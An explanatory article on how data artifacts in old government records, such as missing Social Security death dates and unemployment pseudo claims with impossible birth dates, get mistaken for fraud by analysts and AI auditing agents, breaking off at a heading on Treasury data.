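# AI agents auditing old government records: how data artifacts get mistaken for fraud

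## Old government records, fraud and AI auditing agents

An AI auditing agent is a language model that plans and runs its own queries on a set of records, interprets the results, and reports findings or acts on them. Governments hold many records that such an agent could audit, including benefit payments, loan applications and Social Security files. Some go back decades, and they contain data artifacts, which are patterns that look like fraud but come from how people and computers recorded, stored, converted or matched the data. In 2025, missing death dates in the US Social Security number file contributed to public claims of mass payments to dead people.

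Mistaking a data artifact for fraud matters because an agency can act on the mistake. A flag marks a record for review without asserting guilt. A finding is a conclusion that fraud or an overpayment occurred. An adverse action is a step that harms a person, such as stopping a benefit, raising a debt or imposing a penalty. The path from a stored record to an adverse action includes a query, often a match against a second database, and an inference about what the result means. An error at any of these points can carry through to the adverse action.

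### What agencies record and what they leave out

An administrative record is an entry an agency keeps to run a program rather than to describe the population accurately, which explains many of the oddities in it. Staff keep a field correct when a payment depends on it. An imaginary food-assistance office, for example, needs a household's size and income to set the monthly benefit, so applicants supply them, caseworkers check them, and mistakes soon show up in payments. The same form may have a box for occupation. If no calculation uses the box, a caseworker can leave it blank, or never update it when the person changes jobs, and the program still pays the right amount. An outsider who later counts the blanks will learn very little about the applicants, because the blanks mostly reflect how the office fills in its forms.

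Age makes this worse because rules change, and a code can take on a new meaning while the old entries stay as they were. Agencies also replace their systems, using conversion software to copy the old entries into a new design. If the new system requires a date where the old one allowed a blank, the software has to fill it in, creating a valid-looking entry that no one ever reported. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described outdated and insecure systems as common across the UK public sector. The data dictionary, which states what each field and code in a database means, should explain such entries, but for an old system it may be incomplete, and only a few long-serving staff may know the rest.

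### Fraud, error and improper payment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, distinguishes fraud, improper payments and error, which are often confused. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, his January testimony to a House subcommittee, GAO chief scientist Sterling Thomas (2026) said that fraud involves obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including an underpayment, whatever the cause. Error covers the unintentional causes. A clerk's typing mistake, a claimant's misreading of a form and a forged identity can all produce improper payments, but only the forger has committed fraud. Thomas added that courts or other adjudicators decide whether an act is fraudulent. By that standard, a query can identify only possible fraud.

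If missing or insufficient documents prevent an agency from determining whether a payment was proper, the law requires the agency to count it as improper. A lost file therefore raises the improper-payment total even if the right person got the right amount. This is one reason the total is not a measure of theft. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) put federal improper payments at about $186 billion for fiscal 2025, of which about $153 billion was overpayments. The figure leaves out some programs that agencies consider at risk.

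Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts its overpayments by cause. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department checked samples of claims and estimated £6.8 billion of fraud in 2025-26, £2.0 billion of claimant error and £1.1 billion of official error, meaning mistakes by government bodies. It classes an overpayment as fraud if it suspects fraudulent intent, which is a much weaker test than a formal finding of fraud. The line between the two kinds of error is also disputed. The department has counted some undeclared income from other benefits as claimant error, although its own records show which benefits the person receives. The auditors have objected to this since 2018-19.

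A database alone can't establish willful misrepresentation, because that depends on what a person knew, what the form asked and what the person meant by the answer. A table usually holds only the answer, and sometimes not even that, since a clerk or a data conversion may have supplied the value. *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (Dieffenbach, 2026), by the executive director of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a US watchdog that Congress created in 2020, describes a comparison of low-income housing records with applications for pandemic business loans. In over 40,000 cases, the loan application gave a much higher income than the housing file. The committee called this potential fraud in more than $860 million of loans. Dieffenbach said that people may have misreported their income on purpose or that someone may have stolen their identity, in which case the person named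 in the record is the victim. The comparison also joined people on "similar identifying information", so some mismatches could in principle come from pairing two different people, and these would look the same in the data as the other two cases.

States have contested federal findings on similar grounds. The Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* shares a Politico report that Ohio and Georgia accused the US Agriculture Department's watchdog of having "incorrectly identified" errors in a food-assistance fraud review. Ohio got its figure reduced by tens of millions of dollars.

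### How much fraud there is, and what data matching finds

Fraud is still a serious problem. GAO estimates that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to it. The range is wide and based on data from fiscal 2018 to 2022, which includes the pandemic programs, but even the low end is large. In Britain, the £6.8 billion estimate amounts to 4.2 percent of benefit spending outside the State Pension. Chad Bungard of the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office said that criminals are turning to AI just as the government is (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*).

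Some fraud is also very hard to detect without a computer. Dieffenbach described a scheme in which over 100 applicants in 24 states filed more than 450 applications and drew $2.6 million in loans. A clerk who handles one application at a time would almost certainly miss it. His committee also drew a random sample from 67.5 million funded applications and asked the Social Security Administration whether each Social Security number was real, whether it matched the name and birth date, and whether the person was alive. From the answers, the committee estimated that about $79 billion had gone to applications with potentially stolen or invalid numbers. The agency that keeps the records interpreted them, which removes one source of misreading, but the result is still an estimate of potential fraud.

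Simple tools have produced results too. Thomas told Congress that, after GAO prompted it, the Small Business Administration checked its early pandemic loans using set rules and no AI, and identified $4.7 billion that went to ineligible recipients or unauthorized uses. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service, which lets agencies check payments against lists of dead or otherwise ineligible people, reported net benefits of $109 million from its first year of access to Social Security's full death data.

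Another of Thomas's examples is a GAO analysis that matched health-insurance tax credits against death records and found over 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4 percent of the total. In 7,000 cases, the reported death came before enrollment. Those cases look suspicious, although a wrong death date would produce the same result. In the rest, the person could have enrolled while alive and died later, which may mean an improper payment but doesn't require anyone to have lied. GAO called the analysis preliminary and referred to potential fraud.

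### How an auditing agent works

Suppose an agency gives an AI agent access to a benefits database and asks it to look for fraud. The agent first reads the schema, which describes the database's tables and fields, what each field means and how the tables connect. In practice, the agent may get only the names and formats of the fields. Without a data dictionary, it has to guess what a field means from its name and contents.

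Next it writes a query. It might decide to look for bank accounts that receive benefits for many people, a pattern that does sometimes expose organized fraud:

```
SELECT bank_account, COUNT(DISTINCT person_id)
FROM payments
GROUP BY bank_account
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT person_id) > 5;
```

This lists every account that receives payments for more than five people. Suppose it returns 300 accounts. They are anomalies in the sense that most accounts serve one person or one household. So far, the agent has described the table correctly.

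The agent then explains the result, and this step carries most of the risk. An account with forty recipients could belong to a fraud ring or to a care home that manages its residents' money, or it could be a dummy number that staff typed in for everyone who gets a paper check. The query result is identical in all three cases, so the agent needs outside information to tell them apart, such as the data dictionary, a register of care homes or a phone call by a staff member. Finally, depending on its permissions, the agent may write a memo, open a case, draft a letter to the claimant or put a hold on the payment.

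Older automation divides this work differently. With a fixed rule, a person decides in advance what to look for ("flag any account with more than five recipients, except registered care homes") and the computer applies the condition to every record. A bad rule causes the same error in every case it covers, but anyone with access can read the rule and see the problem. A statistical model trained on past cases gives each new case a risk score, often without a reason that a caseworker could check. Thomas warned that incorrect labels in the historical data can lead to false results, and that false positives can delay or deny payments to people entitled to them. For example, if past investigators wrongly marked care-home residents as fraudulent, the model will tend to give later residents high scores.

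An agent chooses the question, the threshold and the interpretation, and it may choose differently the next time someone runs it. No official has to approve the query beforehand. The agent's fluent prose can also make a guess about a data field read like knowledge. But the same freedom lets an agent notice that an account seems to belong to an institution and check, whereas a rule or a score is limited to the checks someone built into it.

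### What governments run in late 2026

Judging by their public descriptions, the prominent government systems of late 2026 are not agents in this sense. The most ambitious is the Fraud Prevention Engine of the US pandemic watchdog, which can review about 20,000 funding applications per second. Dieffenbach's statement describes a proof of concept, trained on roughly 5 million pandemic loan applications, that combines machine-learning models with rules-based flags, such as those for invalid Social Security numbers. Each application gets a risk score and one of three results: no issues, irregularities, or signs of a fraud scheme. People then analyze the suspected schemes before anyone opens a formal investigation.

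US states are moving fastest on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid, and where they have a financial incentive to reduce errors. Under the 2025 federal tax and spending law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits starting in October 2027. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. It counts both overpayments and underpayments, and Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, noted that mistakes are the main cause. The rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, so a state can lower its rate while some eligible families go without food aid.

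Michigan's tool, MiCARA, uses AI and rules-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before a case is approved. David Knezek, the state health department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee that it helps employees go through cases line by line, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A department spokesperson told Michigan Advance that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. The state's public descriptions don't say what kind of model the tool uses. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the state ran 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or under nine dollars per case reviewed. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

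Nevada and West Virginia bought a scoring product from the software company SAS. In Nevada, it ranks cases by risk so that caseworkers can start with those most likely to contain errors. West Virginia expects its version to be fully running by early 2027. SAS markets the product as a way to reduce errors from both human mistakes and deliberate fraud. Treating the two together suits a state trying to lower its error rate, but it blurs the distinction a claimant would care about most. Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning with the same aim. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) described the systems that states are buying as untested.

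International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that scores claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and selects some for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, it said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, because these reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, are officially checks on whether the amount is right. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a selected claim may turn out to be overpaid, underpaid or fraudulent. The word "directly" still matters, because a review can end in a suspicion of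 fraud.

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* credits Targeted Case Reviews with £581 million of savings over three years, more than DWP expected. It also reports that only 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, even though the reviews target claims at risk of being wrong. DWP told a parliamentary committee that its established machine-learning model, which scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, had saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review.

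The best-known failures of automated auditing did not involve AI agents. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, and MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, were rule-based, while the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk score. Applying their lessons to agents therefore relies on inference rather than observation. The inference is fairly strong for problems that stem from the records or agency procedure, since a misleading field misleads whoever queries it, and an unchecked debt notice does the same harm whatever software produced it. The inference is much weaker about how often an agent would go wrong, because an agent can look for innocent explanations that a fixed rule doesn't cover, but can also invent an explanation involving fraud that no rule-writer would have thought of.

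## Missing death dates in the Social Security number file

The Numident is the US Social Security Administration's (SSA's) master file of everyone issued a Social Security number. It was built from applications for Social Security cards, so a record holds a person's name, date and place of birth, parents' names and, if the agency has entered one, date of death. In early 2025, millions of records for people who would have been over 100 had no date of death. Elon Musk and President Trump presented these records as signs of mass fraud, but SSA's inspector general had examined the same gap two years earlier and reached a very different conclusion.

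### How a death reaches the file

The Social Security Administration (SSA) gets most of its death reports from the states and the rest from families, funeral homes, federal agencies and banks, according to its *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025). SSA matches each report against its payment records and enters the date of death on the Numident. It uses the Numident to produce the Death Master File, which other federal agencies check to avoid paying dead people. The Commerce Department sells banks and other customers a smaller version that leaves out the deaths states reported.

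A death can get lost at any of these steps. The Numident goes back to 1936, when records were on paper, and computerized death records began only in 1962, according to Brookings. If someone died in 1950 and nobody told the agency, the death field is probably still empty. The agency may also leave people out of the Death Master File even when their dates of death are on the Numident. In one audit, the SSA Office of Inspector General found about 8.7 million such people.

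The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps benefit records in separate files from the Numident. The Master Beneficiary Record covers retirement, survivors and disability benefits, and the Supplemental Security Record covers payments based on need. Everyone who ever got a Social Security number is in the Numident, but a person enters the Master Beneficiary Record by applying for benefits or when a family member claims on that person's work record. SSA had issued about 531 million numbers by March 2023, and about 68 million people receive Social Security benefits, so most Numident records belong to people the agency isn't paying. An empty death field in the Numident means only that nobody entered a death, and the payment files show whether the person is being paid.

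### The claim about 150-year-olds

The claim began with a different dataset. In early February 2025, members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, thought Treasury payment data showed money going to people who were dead or had no Social Security number. They had misread the data, according to *Inside DOGE's Chaotic Takeover of Social Security*, a New York Times investigation by Berzon, Nehamas and Bernard. On February 11, Musk said at the White House that a "cursory examination" of Social Security had turned up people who were 150 years old.

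On February 16, Elon Musk posted a table on X that counted people by age "with the death field set to FALSE", and joked that vampires might be collecting Social Security. Sherman and Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk’s chart doesn’t prove millions of centenarians fraudulently get Social Security* that the table added up to more than 398 million people, well above the US population. About 20.7 million were 100 or older, and the age brackets went up to 369. Trump repeated some of the counts to Congress on March 4, including 3.5 million people aged 140 to 149, and added, "And money is being paid to many of them."

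ProPublica reported that Akash Bobba, a 21-year-old coder on the DOGE team, made the table by sorting people with Social Security numbers by age. There is no evidence that AI played any part. A query of roughly this form would be enough:

```
SELECT age_band, COUNT(*)
FROM numident
WHERE date_of_death IS NULL
GROUP BY age_band;
```

Nothing in the table refers to payments. To support what Trump told Congress, someone would have had to match these records to the payment files and count the people currently receiving money. Bobba seems to have understood this. SSA officials told ProPublica that he knew these people weren't receiving benefits and tried to tell Musk. If that is right, the counts and Bobba's reading of them were correct, and the mistake was releasing the table without his explanation.

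Leland Dudek, then the acting commissioner of SSA, said on February 19 that people with no recorded date of death "are not necessarily receiving benefits". SSA paid 89,106 people aged 99 or older in December 2024, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Musk Exaggerate Scale of Improper Social Security Payments to the Dead*. It also stops payments automatically, with rare exceptions, once a person's listed age passes 115, so someone listed as 150 on the Numident would be unlikely to receive payments even if nobody had noticed the death.

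### How the 2023 audit tested the anomaly

The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) is a good model for handling missing death dates. The auditors found about 18.9 million Numident records with a birth date in 1920 or earlier and no date of death. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the country. Nearly all of the people in those records therefore had to be dead, unless their birth dates were wrong or they lived abroad. The auditors couldn't tell from this comparison whether anyone was collecting money in their names, so they checked other records.

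The auditors first checked current payments and found that about 44,000 of the 18.9 million, or 0.2 percent, were receiving them. That is fewer than the number of living centenarians, so all 44,000 may have been alive. The auditors didn't establish how many were, so 44,000 is an upper limit on the number of dead people being paid in this group, not an estimate.

The payment files also held older information. Only about 1.1 million of the 18.9 million people had a record in them at all, and most of those records already contained a death:

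- For about 623,000 people, SSA had stopped the payments and entered the death in the payment record, but never on the Numident. One was a retiree born in 1917 who died in April 2005.
- For about 144,000 others, the death was on a payment record that existed because the family had claimed survivors benefits. One man born in 1895 died in 1956, and his widow drew benefits until 1973.

The other 17.8 million had not filed for or received any of the federal benefits in these files since the 1970s. This rules out the most obvious fraud, in which a relative keeps cashing a dead retiree's checks. Some of these people may have drawn benefits when records were kept on paper and died before the electronic files began.

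Another 1.7 million records involved second Social Security numbers, which SSA sometimes knowingly assigns, linking the person's two records. One man born in 1901 had two numbers, and when SSA learned of his death in 1988, it entered the date on only one of his records. Records like these don't represent unreported deaths. Because some people have more than one record, the 18.9 million records also represent a smaller number of people.

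The auditors then looked up the last year in which anyone had reported earnings under each number:

| Last year with reported earnings | Records (millions) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 1937 to 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1951 to 1972 | 3.9 |
| 1973 to 2021 | 0.4 |

About 18.4 million, or 98 percent, had no earnings in the past 50 years and weren't receiving SSA payments. This is arguably the best of the checks because it doesn't rely on the birth date. If a clerk had typed 1900 for someone born in 1960, that person could well be alive, but comparing the listed age with that of the oldest known human would suggest they were dead. Most people born in 1960 would have earnings after 1973, so the earnings history rules out a large group of living workers with mistyped birth dates.

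Seven million numbers had no earnings at all, which could look like a sign of invented identities. Part of the explanation is that many numbers were issued only to process a benefit claim. Codes on the records show that SSA issued about 6.2 million of the 18.9 million numbers for claims filed before March 1972 by the number holder or a family member. The holder might never have worked under the number. If the claim was for a death, the holder was already dead when SSA issued it.

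The auditors themselves had made a mistake involving these codes. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015) reported that 6.5 million people aged 112 or older had no date of death, and that 6.4 million of the numbers came from claims before March 1972. While preparing the 2023 audit, the auditors discovered that the 2015 data had inadvertently included only records with the codes for such claims. The 6.5 million figure was therefore too low, and the high share from old claims was mostly a result of how the data had been extracted. The error went unnoticed for years even though the office specialized in this work and was using its own agency's data.

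Medicare and state death files supplied about 498,000 deaths beyond those already in SSA's records, bringing the total number of recorded deaths to about 3 million. For most of the remaining 15.8 million people, the auditors had no death report and inferred death because the person would be very old and had gone decades without work or benefits. They thought the death dates were most likely missing because most of these people had died long before electronic death reporting.

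### Did COBOL make people 150 years old?

A different explanation spread faster than the audit. SSA's systems use COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and supposedly fill in a missing birth date as May 20, 1875, the date of an international conference on measurement standards in Paris. Someone with that birth date would be about 150 in 2025. Social media commenters proposed this, and experts who had worked closely with the agency called it plausible, according to Jacobson (2025), *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?* David Gilbert of WIRED then wrote that Musk's findings were very likely a quirk of the language. Fortune (2025) and Brookings repeated the explanation.

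The evidence for the 1875 explanation is thin. SSA does use COBOL, and the language has no built-in date type, so programmers have to choose how to store dates. *What dead people?*, by govintegrity, recounts COBOL specialists' objection that the language has no default date either. That objection defeats the claim that COBOL itself produces 1875. An SSA programmer could in principle have picked that date, but nobody has shown that one did.

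The ages in Musk's table are a better test of whether a default birth date explains the records. Someone born on May 20, 1875 would have been 149 when he posted the table, so a widespread default should have made the band from 140 to 149 far larger than its neighbors. The figures Trump read to Congress show no such spike, with 3.47 million people aged 120 to 129, 3.9 million aged 130 to 139 and 3.5 million aged 140 to 149. FactCheck.org similarly found only 6.5 percent of those listed as 100 or older in the band from 150 to 159. Ten-year bands could hide a small pile-up in 1875, so a default may explain some of the records, but it can't explain most of them. *Social security numbers active for 6.5 million people aged 112* (Ohlemacher, 2015) gives the birth year of the oldest person in the 2015 audit as 1869, which an 1875 default can't explain either.

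Unrecorded deaths fit the spread of birth years much better. People of every working age applied when the agency began issuing numbers in 1936, so failing to record their later deaths would leave missing death dates across many birth years. There would be fewer among the oldest people, as in the table, because someone born in 1865 was about 71 by then and less likely to need a number.

Both explanations undermine Musk's claim, but how to repair the file depends on which one is right. If 1875 stood for "birth date unknown", some of these records could belong to living people in middle age, and marking them all as dead would do serious harm. Marking them as dead is fairly safe if the birth dates are mostly right and the deaths are missing.

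### The case for filling in the dates

The missing death dates do cause problems. For tax years 2016 through 2020, employers and self-employed people reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. These were earnings, not benefits paid to the dead. SSA set them aside, mainly because the names and other details didn't match its records. A mistyped digit could explain some individual reports, but it is unlikely to explain the number that appeared on 405 of the set-aside wage reports or the 210 others that appeared on at least 50 each. Because the Numident recorded no death for these people, SSA didn't treat the wages as earnings after death or investigate possible misuse.

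The 2015 audit began with a tip about a man who had opened bank accounts under several Social Security numbers. Two of the numbers belonged to people born in 1886 and 1893. The Numident still listed both as alive, so a bank checking the Death Master File would not have found them. Ronald Gunia, a retired audit director who worked on both audits, told Sherman and Czopek that very few of the people were getting benefits, but that their numbers were "live and valid, and that's the potential".

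SSA does pay some dead people. A 2021 inspector general's report identified about $298 million in payments after death to about 24,000 beneficiaries between 1998 and 2019, of which the government recovered about $84 million. Berzon and colleagues noted that these people had generally died more recently. A search for payments to the dead should therefore focus on ordinary retirees whose deaths were reported late or not at all and whose ages would not stand out.

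The SSA Office of Inspector General recommended adding the missing death information, and SSA refused. SSA had estimated the cost at $5.5 million to $9.7 million and saw little or no benefit for its own programs, since almost none of the people were receiving payments. It also thought it would need a new regulation, and it worried about recording living people as dead and exposing their personal details through the Death Master File. It suggested that other organizations could presume death from age in their own databases. The Inspector General replied that those organizations might not have accurate birth dates, and that there was little risk in presuming that someone born in the 1800s was dead if they hadn't worked or received SSA payments in over 50 years.

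The refusal makes sense if the Numident exists only to run Social Security. Officials told the auditors that they collect death information for that purpose, not to keep a complete count of American deaths. But the government had also made the file the basis for fraud checks elsewhere. The missing deaths equaled more than a tenth of the 137 million in the full Death Master File, and leaving them out mostly caused problems for users outside Social Security.

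### The clean-up of 2025 and 2026

After Musk's posts, DOGE's leaders directed SSA staff to mark people listed as older than 120 as dead. After four weeks, staff had marked about 9.9 million, according to Fox Business' *Social Security conducting 'major' records cleanup*. In May 2025, after 11 weeks, DOGE announced that the total was about 12.3 million, according to NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* (2025). Some complex cases remained, such as people with two or more birth dates on file. In an internal memo, DOGE had told Dudek that the project would "have no impact on benefits", although it could help other agencies that used the data to catch fraud.

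Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior SSA executive, described the work in a whistleblower disclosure that US Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) attached to a letter to a former DOGE team member. Staff screened out anyone who might be alive or whose surviving spouse might lose benefits. They planned to run a test batch and wait two to four weeks to see whether anyone came in to report that their payments had stopped, but Dudek told them to start the full project immediately. Schofield put the number of records at over three million, which is hard to reconcile with DOGE's 12.3 million. DOGE's figure is much closer to the counts in the 2023 audit, which found 10.9 million people born in 1899 or earlier and another 2.3 million born from 1900 to 1906.

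The corrections have continued since then. In October 2026, the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) reported that 17 million death dates had been added since the start of the Trump administration, presumably including those added by DOGE. The agency said it had used its own systems and State Department data.

Some of the new dates are data artifacts too. According to Schofield's disclosure, staff had no evidence that the people over 115 had died, or of when. The inspector general had conceded in 2023 that recording presumed deaths would put incorrect dates on the Numident. The people are almost certainly dead, so adding the dates makes the file more useful for spotting a stolen number. But an analyst who uses a presumed date to calculate an age at death, or to look for payments after death, could get meaningless results unless the data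 dictionary marks which dates are presumed.

In April 2025 the agency also entered deaths for people it had no reason to think were dead. At the request of the Department of Homeland Security, it gave more than 6,000 living immigrants a death date of March 8, 2025, according to the disclosure. White House officials said these people were on the terrorism watchlist or had FBI criminal records. Schofield said the department supplied no evidence for that claim, and that his office had refused the request as unlawful before someone in the chief information officer's office carried it out. In late April, the department sent a list of 2.7 million more people. A colleague of Schofield's checked a random sample of 25 and found that none were dead. As far as Schofield knew, SSA had not marked these 2.7 million people as dead by the time he left in October 2025. SSA removed the false dates for the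 first group some months after entering them.

### Living people recorded as dead

Most false death records are accidents. A technician types the wrong Social Security number from a genuine death report, or a relative, a bank or another agency submits a mistaken report. According to SSA figures in its Office of Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), the agency posted 5.6 million deaths to the Numident in 2025 and later determined that 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, were wrong.

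That rate may slightly understate SSA's errors. SSA normally receives just over three million death reports a year, so the 5.6 million may include some old deaths from the clean-up, although it is too small to include all of them. Measured against three million reports, 12,504 errors would be about 0.4 percent, slightly above the "less than one-third of 1 percent" that SSA gave in March 2025. It is unclear whether the 12,504 includes the immigrants. The count also covers only errors that SSA has found. A retiree whose payments stop will probably complain quickly, but someone who draws no benefits may not learn of the error until a bank refuses a loan.

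Recording a living person as dead harms that person far more than a missing death date harms someone born in 1890. SSA can take back benefits it has already paid, and the person can lose Medicare coverage, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wrongly Declared Dead* (2025). Once the error reaches other agencies and businesses through the Death Master File, banks may close accounts, lenders may refuse credit, and tax refunds and job applications can stall. SSA recorded Joyce Evans, a Baltimore woman, as dead in 2023 while she was still alive, according to Atlanta Black Star (2025). Her family claims in a lawsuit that the error caused her financial and health problems and may have contributed to her death a few months later. The article reported that SSA had not responded to the suit.

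A person wrongly recorded as dead generally has to prove their identity at a Social Security office. Technicians are supposed to document where the false report came from and what evidence supports removing it. SSA then removes the death from the Numident, which also removes it from the Death Master File, and gives the person a letter to show to banks, creditors and other agencies.

The 2026 audit examined whether SSA had followed its policies on incorrect death records. The auditors identified 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one incorrect death record between January 2020 and December 2024, and drew a random sample of 175. SSA had followed its policies in 95 cases, or 54 percent. In 78 cases, or 45 percent, technicians had not documented why the death was recorded, why they removed it, or both. In 61 of those 78, the required evidence screen didn't exist. Given the sample size, the 45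 percent figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

In the last two cases, technicians had corrected the death but had not updated the payment records to reinstate any benefits. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same share of all 24,219 would be around 280 people. The auditors concluded that documentation was missing because the policy technicians usually follow when a "dead" person turns out to be alive doesn't direct them to the separate procedure that requires it. Without that documentation, SSA can't work out why it keeps recording living people as dead, and an employee who receives another death report for the same person may be unable to tell that the last one was false.

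## Placeholder values and fields that do not mean what they seem to

A filled field can be more misleading than a blank one, such as a missing death date in the Social Security file, because a blank at least looks like a gap. A placeholder value is an entry, such as 1 January 1900 or 9999, that fills a field when the true value is unknown or staff have deliberately hidden it. Maine's labor department, for example, held back some unemployment payments while it checked for fraud. According to PenBay Pilot's *Maine Dept. of Labor cancels thousands of suspected fraudulent unemployment claims*, the held claims showed a status of "paid" with a date of 9/9/9999. Anyone adding up the "paid" claims would have included money the state was still holding.

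### The unemployment claims of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, DOGE posted on X that it had found three groups of improbable people among those claiming unemployment benefits since 2020. Fox Business' *DOGE finds thousands of fake unemployment claims* quoted the figures:

| Age or birth date on record | Claimants | Benefits | Average per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 115 years old | 24,500 | $59 million | $2,400 |
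| 1 to 5 years old | 28,000 | $254 million | $9,100 |
| Born more than 15 years in the future | 9,700 | $69 million | $7,100 |

DOGE said it had uncovered $382 million in fraudulent claims, including $41,000 supposedly claimed by someone with a birth date in 2154. Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer called the result "another incredible discovery" and promised to catch the thieves. An Associated Press report by Sedensky (2025), *Elon Musk’s DOGE is claiming victory after uncovering $382 million*, noted that DOGE gave no details of its method and that federal investigators seemed to have found the same fraud years earlier. Former officials thought that many of the strange dates came from "pseudo claims", which states create after they catch an impostor.

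### How a pseudo claim gets an impossible birth date

The process works roughly like this:

1. An impostor files a claim under a stolen name and Social Security number. The state may pay benefits before anyone notices.
2. The state investigates and determines that the claim is fraudulent.
3. Staff move the details of the impostor's claim to a new record under an invented identity, which is the pseudo claim. The victim can then apply for benefits without the old fraud triggering an automated check, and the state keeps the evidence.
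4. Staff give the new record an obviously false birth date so that they can recognize it later.

The Labor Department suggested pseudo claims to the states in a guidance letter, Levine (2021), *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance UI Claims*. Sedensky placed the letter in spring 2020, but it is dated April 13, 2021. Levine told states to create a pseudo claim only after determining fraud, and said that an automated system must not make that determination, so a pseudo claim should mean that a person found fraud.

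Levine's description of pseudo claims doesn't mention changing birth dates, but a later department memo, Parton (2023), *Response to Draft Alert Memorandum*, describes a state that intentionally used much older ones. Former officials told Bloomberg Law that states also used future dates (*DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say*, 2025). Evermore (2025), who had worked on unemployment insurance at the department under President Biden, explained that a dummy date lets staff pull up all the known fraud at once.

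So these records often represent real fraud. If DOGE's list consisted of pseudo claims, its mistake was to present the fraud as newly discovered when states had already found and labeled it. Anyone who added the $382 million to earlier fraud totals could count the same thefts twice.

The impossible dates also give the wrong idea of how the thefts happened. If a state added the date afterward, the impostor's application may well have listed the victim's real birth date, in which case a rule rejecting applicants born in 2154 would not have stopped it.

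John Pallasch, who ran the Labor Department's employment and training arm during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg Law that DOGE, in its rush for a win, ignored the real issue of whether states were recovering the money they had lost to fraud.

### What share do pseudo claims explain?

The best evidence comes from a dispute in 2023. *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight* (Hantz, 2023), an alert from the Labor Department's inspector general, identified almost $1.3 billion in potentially fraudulent benefits from March 2020 through April 2022. About $1.23 billion went to claims under the Social Security numbers of children under 14, and $66.5 million to claims under those of people 100 or older. Hantz acknowledged that some of the claims could be legitimate.

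The auditors compared the number of centenarians on the claims with census counts. Michigan appeared to have paid benefits to 58.5 percent of its centenarians. The apparent share was between 18.8 and 22.9 percent in Rhode Island, California and Georgia, and averaged 1.2 percent in the other 46 states.

Parton replied that Michigan, the state with the highest figure, had paid a far smaller share of its centenarians. According to the state, about 90 percent of the records the auditors had reviewed were pseudo records. Hantz answered that the department had supplied no evidence for the 90 percent figure. She calculated that even if it was right, Michigan would still have paid 5.9 percent of its centenarians, almost five times the average elsewhere. The two offices also disagreed about whether the department had mentioned the altered birth dates before its formal reply.

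The 90 percent figure is therefore one state's own estimate for one age group. Neither memo gives a share for the other three outlier states or for the children. The figure also can't be applied directly to DOGE's list, which used different age groups and covered a longer period.

Children account for two-thirds of DOGE's total, so their records matter most. Sedensky attributed the records of both toddlers and centenarians to pseudo claims, but Parton's memo discusses only the centenarians. Some of the children's numbers could have been stolen without any state discovering the theft. Parton noted that Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the emergency program for people outside the regular system, relied mainly on applicants' own statements, which made it easier to claim under a child's number.

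The birth dates may also have innocent explanations. DOGE didn't explain how it calculated ages. If it used ages as of April 2025, the children aged one to five were born between spring 2019 and spring 2024, which covers most of the period in which the claims were filed. Software that filled empty birth dates with the application date would create a similar group. A system that stored years as two digits could turn a birth year of 1954 into 2054, although that wouldn't explain 2154. These are guesses, but comparing the records with the original applications would test them.

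If Michigan's account is right, pseudo claims probably explain most of the state's claimants listed as 100 or older. They could also explain many of the claimants listed as over 115 or not yet born. The pseudo claims' share of the $382 million is unknown. States could settle this by comparing their lists of pseudo claims with DOGE's records.

The data had also reached people who were less likely to understand it. Bloomberg Law reported that states had given it to the inspector general, and that in March 2025 Chavez-DeRemer told the inspector general to give the department's employment and training arm "unfettered access". A birth date that a state employee would recognize as a label could easily look like a discovery to someone who received the data two steps later.

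### The Treasury field and the $4.7 trillion

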